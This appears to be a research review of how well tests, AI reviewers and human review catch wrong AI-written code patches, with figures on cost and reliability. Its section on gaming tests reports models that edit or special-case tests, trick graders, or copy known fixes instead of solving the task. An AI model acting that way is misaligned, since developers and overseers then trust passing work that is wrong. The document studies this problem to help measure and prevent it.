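Stronger models have a higher p, but their wrong answers may also be harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's passing solutions can still be more reliable overall. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, 97% of passing solutions would be correct, compared with 88% for p = 0.1 and f = 0.015. But on a task where the stronger model's p was 0.1 and f stayed at 0.31, only 26% would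 be correct.

Newer systems often add a trained verifier, a model that estimates how likely a patch is to be correct. Unlike a fixed test suite, a verifier has an adjustable threshold for accepting patches, and the best threshold depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied this with published data from a coding agent that made 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With one attempt per task, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had nothing else to submit.

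Filtering helped when there were more attempts. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. On average, it solved 0.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points fewer for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.6 points fewer for picking an attempt at random. A trained verifier can therefore raise the limit on how many tasks repeated attempts can solve, though "solved" here means passing the benchmark's tests, which also accept some wrong patches.

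Comparing attempts can provide evidence that the tests do not. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected patches from six agents for each SWE-bench Verified task. Its program, PatchFusion, looks for edits that several patches share and uses them to choose or assemble one patch, without using test results. PatchFusion solved 426 of the 500 tasks. The best single agent solved 396, and 443 were solved by at least one agent. Taking the most common output had helped little with GenProg's patches, which tended to be wrong in the same ways. Patches from six different agents may have fewer mistakes in common.

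### Generated tests

Most open issues come without a test, so many agents write one and use it to choose or revise their patch. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such tests can be trusted, using the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one program wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue. If the patch failed the test, a language model decided which was at fault and revised it, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the developers' hidden tests.

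| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed after refinement, including the above | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |
| Patches that passed only after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |

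In one Django task, the admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked one simple value. The refined patch converted that value correctly but showed a blank placeholder for any value that JSON cannot represent. The hidden tests included such a value and required its ordinary text to be shown.

Refinement with Claude produced eight patches that passed the hidden tests, but one was for a task that already had a passing patch. Refinement also broke two patches that had passed, so the net gain was five tasks.

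A test can become much weaker evidence once an agent has used it to revise a patch. If correct patches pass with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, passing multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by s/f, which is 10 when s = 1 and f = 0.1. Suppose an agent revises its wrong patches until 80% of them pass. Then f is 0.8, and passing multiplies the odds by only 1.25. Choosing among many patches has a similar effect even if the agent never reads the test. With f = 0.1, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 wrong patches will pass, if each passes independently.

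Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish checks that influence the search from evidence held back for the final assessment. To keep a final check separate, an evaluator has to withhold both the test and its result until the agent has chosen a patch. Even if the agent can't see the test's code, it can use a "fail" result to decide what to try next.

Ahmed and colleagues also ran refinement without showing Claude the generated test. This produced 18 newly passing patches, 13 of which failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld other debugging information, refinement produced 14, of which 8 failed. Given the small numbers, these failure rates (72% and 57%) are close to the 64% with the test visible, so much of the problem may come from the difficulty of the remaining tasks rather than from the model fitting its code to the test. Developer-written tests worked much better. When the researchers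 revealed them, only 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them failed the regression tests.

### Test results as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A common form for coding agents repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, say eight.
2. Software runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing.
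3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose only one of the eight patches passes, and it is wrong. The average reward is 1/8, and subtracting it leaves the wrong patch with 7/8 and each of the others with −1/8. Training then makes the wrong approach more likely. If a correct patch had passed too, both would have received 6/8, because the reward depends only on whether a patch passes.

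Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so its errors don't average out over many attempts, as random grading errors tend to.

Tests that accept wrong patches are common in public training data. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check 17,861 training tasks from three collections, partly by writing wrong patches and running the tests on them. For 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible wrong patch earned the full reward.

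A model might never write those patches, so Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches that agents had written. All of them had passed their tests, and developers had used them to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan could test 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from it on a case that the issue describes. An AI reviewer judged 60 patches wrong (6.9% of the 873), including one that had dropped two security checks from a component that issues access tokens. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second collection and 2.3% in a third. No person checked these judgments, and a second AI reviewer marked 32 more of the 873 patches as wrong.

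In an experiment planned in advance, Zhang tested whether weak rewards make a model worse. Zhang trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, using about three original tests per task as the reward. A second run used about a hundred generated tests per task instead. The weaker original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger suite did only 0.2 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

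The share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances did not grow during training. The model had produced the same wrong outputs before training, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang does not extend the finding to larger models, longer training or larger tasks.

### How often do models game tests?

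A wrong patch can pass because the tests miss a mistake. It can also pass because the model worked around the tests, either by changing them or by writing code that treats the tested cases specially, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because someone has to judge whether a passing patch is a real solution.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by changing tests to contradict the task description. They told the models to follow the description, so every pass counted as gaming. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which they altered one expected result, and 54% of those in which they added a test that contradicted an existing one. Gaming was much rarer on LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one altered result.

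Several countermeasures reduced gaming on the tasks with contradictory tests:

| Countermeasure | Tasks | Model | Gaming before | Gaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
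| Option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut gaming to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and prevented models from editing the tests, but models could still game them in other ways. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the average gaming rate from 33% to 38%.

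Models released in 2026 still game tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's rate of gaming tests as 37.5% on another set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when it was told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These figures cannot be compared with GPT-5's on ImpossibleBench, which uses different problems.

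These rates don't apply to ordinary work because they come from impossible tasks, which can't be passed honestly. On standard benchmarks, researchers can remove known shortcuts and see how far scores fall. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 of 60 SWE-bench Pro attempts, and that it had obtained the known fix or the hidden tests in 19 of the 60. After they blocked access to the fixes and tests, the model solved 30, and they found no further cases of it obtaining either.

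Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, reported in June 2026 that a stricter setup reduced Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 91.2% to 82.0%. It found larger drops for newer models than for older ones, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model it tested on hard, unseen problems tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, even when none was available. A copied fix may well be correct, so copying inflates scores without necessarily producing wrong patches, but it would not help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

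### Can better tests offset the pressure?

If training rewards wrong patches because the tests are weak, developers can strengthen the tests. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 5,351 training tasks that had accepted a wrong patch, adding tests to reject such patches, much as SWE-ABS does for a benchmark. The reference fix had to pass every new test, and each test had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. They succeeded for 4,909 tasks.

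Liu and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 200 steps with the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the original tests, it never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. It appeared to learn more of its training tasks with the original tests. By step 250, it passed 40.9% of them on all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong patches that had earned the reward.

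This is the best direct evidence that better tests improve training, but most of the study's comparisons use a single run per setting. SWE-bench Verified also accepts some wrong patches, so the higher score does not prove that fewer of the model's passing patches were wrong. Zhang found almost no benefit from stronger tests, but used a smaller model and simpler tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained only on tasks whose tests had known gaps, where better tests should help most.

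New tests need checking too. Rajan used a language model to write tests that would block wrong patches, and of the 105 that ran properly, 65 rejected the reference fix. Running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch catches these errors. With this check, Rajan's automatic process produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan also cites a study of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which repeated rounds of attack and repair cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at tricking the graders from 69.9% to 12.1%.

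Repairing a benchmark by hand can take a lot of work and still leave tests that wrong patches can pass. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 tasks from the new version, and it succeeded on 23.

Models rarely seem to submit patches this bad when nobody asks them to look for weaknesses, but estimates vary widely. On DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong, and describes this as a lower bound. TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined, but it used different attempts and a different standard of proof.

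How well a test suite catches wrong fixes also depends on which model writes them. On the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4% of tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Some of those differences may be harmless, but tests that were adequate for one model may not be for its successor. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model that writes the patches changes.

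## What does it cost a person to check a fix, and how reliable is the check?

Tests, filters and repeated attempts all let some wrong patches through, so a developer usually reads a patch before accepting it. Reading takes time, and a developer who rejects the patch still has to fix the bug. A tool that supplies patches can therefore take up more time than it saves.

### When is a patch worth reading?

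Suppose a tool offers a developer one plausible patch for a bug. Reviewing the patch takes v minutes, writing a fix from scratch takes w minutes, and the patch is correct with probability q. Assume for now that the developer always recognises a wrong patch and writes a fix after rejecting one. The expected time with the tool is v + (1 − q)w, compared with w without it, so the tool saves time only if

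v < qw

Suppose a fix would take a developer an hour to write. If 4% of patches are correct, about the share among PraPR's plausible patches, the developer can spend at most 2.4 minutes reviewing each one before using the tool takes longer than writing the fix. If 50% are correct, the limit is 30 minutes. The 50% rate is closer to that of the coding agents of 2024 and 2025, since METR's maintainers would have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

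The limit stays the same if the developer keeps reading patches until one is correct, as long as each patch has the same independent chance of being correct. The developer then reads 1/q patches on average, which takes v/q minutes. This is less than w exactly when v is less than qw. At 4%, the developer reads an average of 25 patches per fix. But real patches for one bug are not independent, and for many bugs a tool produces no correct patch at all. For the libtiff bug with 1,703 plausible patches, a developer reading in random order at one minute per patch would need about 14 hours on average to reach the correct one.

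A developer may also be able to repair a wrong patch instead of starting again. If the repair takes f minutes, the tool saves time when v < w − (1 − q)f. This limit is higher than the original one whenever a repair takes less time than a new fix. Time spent writing instructions for the tool or waiting for it counts towards v.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. Let a be the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, as before. Suppose that each wrong patch the reviewer accepts eventually costs D minutes on top of the time to write the proper fix. D covers finding the fault later, undoing its effects and dealing with any harm to users. The condition becomes

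v < q(1 − r)w − (1 − q)aD

The first term is the writing time that correct patches save, and the second is the expected damage from wrong ones. The table gives the longest review that is still worthwhile for a one-hour fix. The imperfect reviewer accepts 20% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| Share of patches correct | Perfect reviewer | Imperfect reviewer, D = 0 | Imperfect reviewer, D = 4 hours |
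|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.4 min | 2.2 min | Never pays |
| 50% | 30 min | 27 min | 3 min |
| 90% | 54 min | 49 min | 44 min |

If 4% of patches are correct, the tool wastes more time than it saves, even if reviews take no time. Out of 100 patches, the reviewer accepts about 4 correct ones, which save roughly 4 hours of writing, and about 19 wrong ones, which waste 77 hours.

By the same formula, spending extra time t on each patch saves time overall if it lowers the false acceptance rate by more than t/[(1 − q)D]. With half the patches correct and D at four hours, ten extra minutes save time if they lower the rate by more than 8 percentage points. With 90% correct, even a review that caught every wrong patch would justify less than five extra minutes per patch. Developers who want to save time will therefore read less carefully as a tool improves, and will be more likely to accept the wrong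 patches that remain. If D is 100 hours, as it might be for a security flaw, catching every wrong patch would justify two extra hours of review per patch, even with 90% correct.

The model treats the developer's own fix as always correct. If handwritten fixes are sometimes wrong too, their expected damage should count in the tool's favour.

### How long does checking take?

The model requires v and w for the same patches. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified patches, maintainers recorded how long each review took (v) and estimated how long they would need to write a proper pull request from scratch (w), but METR's report gives neither figure.

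An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated repair times instead. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring a patch up to standard, or 26 minutes for the four patches that had passed the developers' tests.

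Since none of the patches was acceptable, q was zero, and a developer who discarded every unacceptable patch could only have lost time. Repairing the patches could still have saved time. With w at 78 minutes and f at 26, a test-passing patch saves time if the developer can read and understand it in under 52 minutes. For all 15 patches, the limit is 36 minutes. Both limits assume that the repair estimates exclude reading time and that the 15 tasks were about as long as those in the full set. METR calls the estimates very rough. Researchers made them by comparing each patch with the reference fix, and the developers who knew the projects best might have been faster or stricter.

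Most of the repair work on the four test-passing patches had little to do with the main logic, which was wrong in only one of them. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation and three broke the project's formatting or typing rules. An agent could probably do some of this work itself if told to. That would reduce f, but the patch would take just as long to understand.

The size of the change also affects review time. The tasks in this study involved over 500 changed lines on average, compared with about 17 for the reference fixes in METR's later SWE-bench Verified sample. A reviewer can read 17 lines several times in a few minutes, so review times for such patches would be a poor guide to a 500-line change, where the reviewer also has to work out how the parts fit together.

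On a larger scale, Google reports that the average change takes its author about 60 minutes of active "shepherding" between being sent for review and being merged (Bhati, 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). This is the author's time, not the reviewer's, so it is not a measure of v. Authors also spend it on changes they wrote by hand, so most of it cancels out when comparing a tool's patch with a handwritten one. Extra rounds of revision for AI-written changes would count against the tool, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such extra rounds across 718 firms that adopted AI tools.

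Developers who work with an agent interactively do much of their checking before any formal review. Bhati cites a Stanford collection of 6,000 coding-agent sessions in which users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of turns. Only 44% of the agent's code survived into the users' saved changes. In a Microsoft study that Bhati also cites, 19 developers worked with an agent on 33 real issues and resolved about half. Those who worked in small steps did better than those who asked for a complete solution. Working in small steps spreads verification over many short checks and lets the developer stop a bad approach before there is a whole patch to read.

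### Meta's trials of suggested patches

Reviewers may spend time on a suggested patch even when nobody has asked them to check it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of this effect at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer asked for a code change, a tool called MetaMateCR used GPT-4o to write a patch. Meta displayed the patch only if it passed the build, style and test checks or the reviewer approved it, so most of the displayed patches were plausible in the sense used here.

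In the first trial, both the reviewer and the author of the code could see the AI patch. Compared with a control group that had no AI patches, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them (the paper's running text gives 5.5% for both). Review times rose with the number of patches shown, even when reviewers only looked at the patches without accepting or rejecting them. Feedback from engineers suggested that reviewers felt they had to vet any AI patch before approving the change.

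Meta withdrew the tool and changed the display so that reviewers had to click to open the patch, while authors still saw it in full.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patch visible to reviewers | Patch collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time from submission to closing | +3.0% (not significant) | +0.3% |
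| Suggested patches that authors applied, as a share of comments that called for a code change | 10.7% | 10.5% |

None of the slowdowns in the second trial was statistically significant, but a smaller slowdown may have remained. Judging by the reported p-value, time in review could have changed by anything from a 4% reduction to a 5% increase. The trials also ran in different weeks, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that authors applied about as many patches in both trials. The reviewers' extra reading had no visible effect on which patches authors used.

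The cost model suggests why the first design was wasteful. Authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw. If a typical fix takes five minutes to write and a fifth of the patches are usable, total checking time must stay under one minute per patch for the patches to save time. In the first trial, two people checked each patch, so their combined time counted towards that minute. Collapsing the patch left the check to the author, who had to deal with the comment anyway.

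A better model also helps. Meta later replaced GPT-4o with a model trained on the company's code and review comments, and authors then applied 29% of displayed patches, up from 21%. They looked at about 3.5 patches for each one they used, down from 4.7. Meta released the new model to everyone at once, so this comparison has no control group.

The trials measured percentages of review time across all the changes in each group, not minutes per patch. They also did not record whether the extra reading caught any faults. If it did, some of the added 5% may have been worthwhile.

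### How often do people judge a patch correctly?

Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, tested how the quality of generated patches affects debugging. They gave 95 participants bugs to fix. Some were told only where the bug was, and others also received a high-quality or low-quality patch. Participants with good patches fixed more bugs correctly, especially difficult ones, but those with bad patches did worse than those with no patch. Neither kind of patch significantly changed how long the work took, which depended mainly on the participant and the bug.

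A bad patch can therefore do harm even if the developer rejects it, because it can lead them to write a wrong fix of their own. The cost model above leaves this out. It also assumes that a good patch saves time, but in this experiment good patches improved the result instead. The participants were debugging unfamiliar programs with patches from early repair tools, and a maintainer reading an agent's patch to their own project might be harder to mislead.

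Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from automated repair programs, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%. Unanimity is a demanding standard. If each developer independently reached the right verdict 91% of the time, all five would agree on about 62% of patches. Assuming independence is generous, since some patches are harder than others and developers can share a misunderstanding, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

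If five judges are each right 91% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict would be wrong on fewer than 1% of patches. But five reviews take five times as much work. If a fix takes an hour to write by hand and half of the patches are correct, each judge would have to finish within six minutes for the reviews to take no more time than the patches save. Researchers can do this for a benchmark, but a project could justify it only where a wrong patch would do serious damage.

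More careful study does not always settle whether a patch is correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) changed 11 of 90 correctness labels on Django patches when they rechecked them against written rules. Maintainers reviewing patches for METR approved only 68% of the human-written patches that had already been merged, which METR attributes partly to subjective judgment. A single reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is wrong unless the reviewer can name an input on which it fails.

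### Does AI shorten the whole job?

Review time matters to a developer only as part of the total time to finish a task. In 2025 METR measured that total in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. The trial worked as follows:

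1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.
3. They did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes its reviewer asked for, and reported their time before and after the review.

When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could work without AI on a task if they did not expect it to help. METR compared the total times, adjusting for each task's forecast difficulty.

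Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which adds about 23 minutes to a task that takes two hours without it. The developers had expected AI to save time, and after the study they still believed it had. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a follow-up trial that METR began in August 2025.

| | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
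|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | – |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | – |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial's strength is that developers defined each task before finding out whether they could use AI. Trials that count lines of code or pull requests can show a gain just because developers write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces. But the first trial's setting was unusually difficult for AI. The developers knew their code very well, the projects averaged over a million lines and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR warned against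 applying the result to other settings or later models.

The slowdown combines time spent writing instructions, waiting, reading, correcting and responding to review, so it does not show how long checking alone takes. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to study how developers spent their time, and found evidence that five of the 21 possible causes it considered had contributed to the slowdown.

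A developer who believed AI had cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes had probably spent about 119 minutes. Developers who misjudge their total time by that much are unlikely to know whether v is below qw in the cost model, so their survey answers about whether reviewing AI code saves time are weak evidence either way.

### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

The follow-up points towards a speed-up, but both of its confidence intervals include zero. METR considers a speed-up likely and thinks the data understate it, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the study. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because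 they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. But if the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

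Some developers were less likely to finish a submitted task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Several developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some reported that the quality of their work, including how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time might not have produced comparable work.

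METR has since tried measures that do not require anyone to give up AI, but each has a weakness. In an analysis of 5,305 logs from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people spent gave a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The method depends entirely on the model's estimates, and people may use an agent for jobs they would never have done by hand.

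Respondents to a METR (2026) survey published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that what people believed about AI's effect had earlier differed from what was measured.

The newest approach gives everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Assigning the task prevents developers from holding back tasks where AI helps most. But both groups had AI, so the pilot shows how much the newer model adds, not how either model compares with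 working by hand. Participants could also measure their progress by timing the script, which is far easier than deciding whether a patch to a large project is correct.

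## Can AI reviewers do the checking?

Reviewing patches takes developers' time, so many teams now have a language model read them first. An AI reviewer may give a verdict (accept or reject), write comments for a person to consider, or both. It costs far less than a developer's time, so its value depends mainly on how many wrong patches it accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

Shen and colleagues measured both rates in November 2026 for three Claude 5.5 models: Opus, Sonnet and the much cheaper Haiku. They chose 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They classed 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, in most cases because the patch failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, which made 810 reviews in total. The effort setting controls how much work a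 model does before it answers.

The reviewer received the issue text and the repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the SWE-ABS tests or the reference fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional fault that matters.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
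|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 | $0.044 | 87.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 | $0.095 | 90.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | $0.120 | 91.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 | $0.023 | 87.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 of 55 (60%) | 3 of 35 | $0.027 | 88.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | $0.047 | 90.3% |
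| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 | $0.002 | 85.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 of 55 (64%) | 7 of 35 | $0.004 | 86.2% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | $0.008 | 89.7% |

The last column assumes that 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of accepted patches would be correct.

All three models caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low, although Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. For Opus, nearly all of the gain came between low and medium effort, where it caught 11 more wrong patches for an extra $0.41 each. Going from medium to high caught one more for an extra $2.30. Haiku improved more from medium to high, and still cost less than a cent per review at high effort.

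### What a nine-cent review is worth

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. By the earlier formula, passing a review by Opus at medium effort about doubles the odds that a patch is correct. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, about a third of the patches it accepted would still be wrong.

A filter this weak can still be worth running because it costs so little. Suppose 167 of 1,000 patches are wrong. Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 of the wrong patches and 48 of the correct ones, for $95. If each wrong patch that gets through wastes four hours and each rejected correct patch takes an hour to rewrite, the reviewer would save about 350 hours and waste 48. The 79 wrong patches it accepts would still waste over 300 hours unless someone else caught them.

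Once an AI reviewer has accepted a patch, it is worth less of a person's time to check it. In this example, a person who caught every wrong patch would save an average of 40 minutes per patch with no AI reviewer, but only 22 minutes per patch among those Opus had accepted. The remaining faults may also be harder to find.

A reviewer's comments can help even when it accepts a wrong patch. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments described the fault that made it wrong. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, but its comments described the fault in 12 of those, so it missed the fault entirely in only 14. A developer who read the comments might have caught those 12, but would also have had to read the comments on correct patches.

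### Doubtful labels

The SWE-ABS tests come from the reference fix, so they may check for behaviour that the issue did not require. Shen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the patch lacked. Of the 55 wrong patches, Claude judged that the behaviour was required for only 6 and not required for 32, and it found 14 unclear. The other three had no failing test, but Shen and colleagues had identified inputs that those patches handle incorrectly. No person checked Claude's judgments.

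If the 32 patches are correct, the reviewers accepted fewer wrong patches and rejected more correct ones than the table suggests. Opus at medium effort accepted 17 of the 32 and rejected 15. Relabelling all 32 as correct would lower its false acceptance rate from 47% to 39% (9 of 23) and raise its false rejection rate from 6% to 25% (17 of 67). The odds multiplier would barely change, from 2.0 to 1.9. But with only 23 wrong patches left, the study would no longer show that high effort beats low effort for any model.

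Some of the false rejections may also have been reasonable, because 18 of the 27 across all settings cited a real defect that the reference fix shares.

All the patches come from one well-known open-source project, and Opus has memorized many of its fixes. Given only the issue text, it reproduced every new line of the reference fix for 38 of 67 issues. Memorizing the fixes did not seem to help it review patches. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of wrong patches for the issues whose fixes it had fully memorized, compared with 27% for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may accept a patch because it resembles the memorized fix, but those issues may also be harder to review.

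Shen develops Trust My Bot, which uses this kind of AI reviewer, and another of the three researchers is a member of the project. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does not favour their product. They registered the plan for the Opus experiment before running it, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

### Reviewers in daily use

AI companies have been working on AI reviewers for several years. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code, using bugs that people had inserted for it to find. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later work on a reviewer for everyday use, which it took on because there was more AI-written code than people could still check thoroughly.

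In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. It also reviews more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). Inside OpenAI, developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

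Anthropic runs several AI agents in parallel on nearly every internal pull request. The agents look for bugs, check one another's findings and post comments, but a person still decides whether to approve the change. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting only a quick look. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted these agents.

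According to Anthropic's figures, published by InfoQ (2026), the tool reported issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. In the same figures, engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

These figures come from the companies that make the tools. They mainly describe whether the comments were useful and do not show how many faults the reviewers missed. A tool that comments only on the most obvious fault in each pull request could have almost all its comments accepted and still miss most other faults. OpenAI chose fewer false alarms over catching more faults, because developers stop trusting a tool that is often wrong. Engineers may also ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect.

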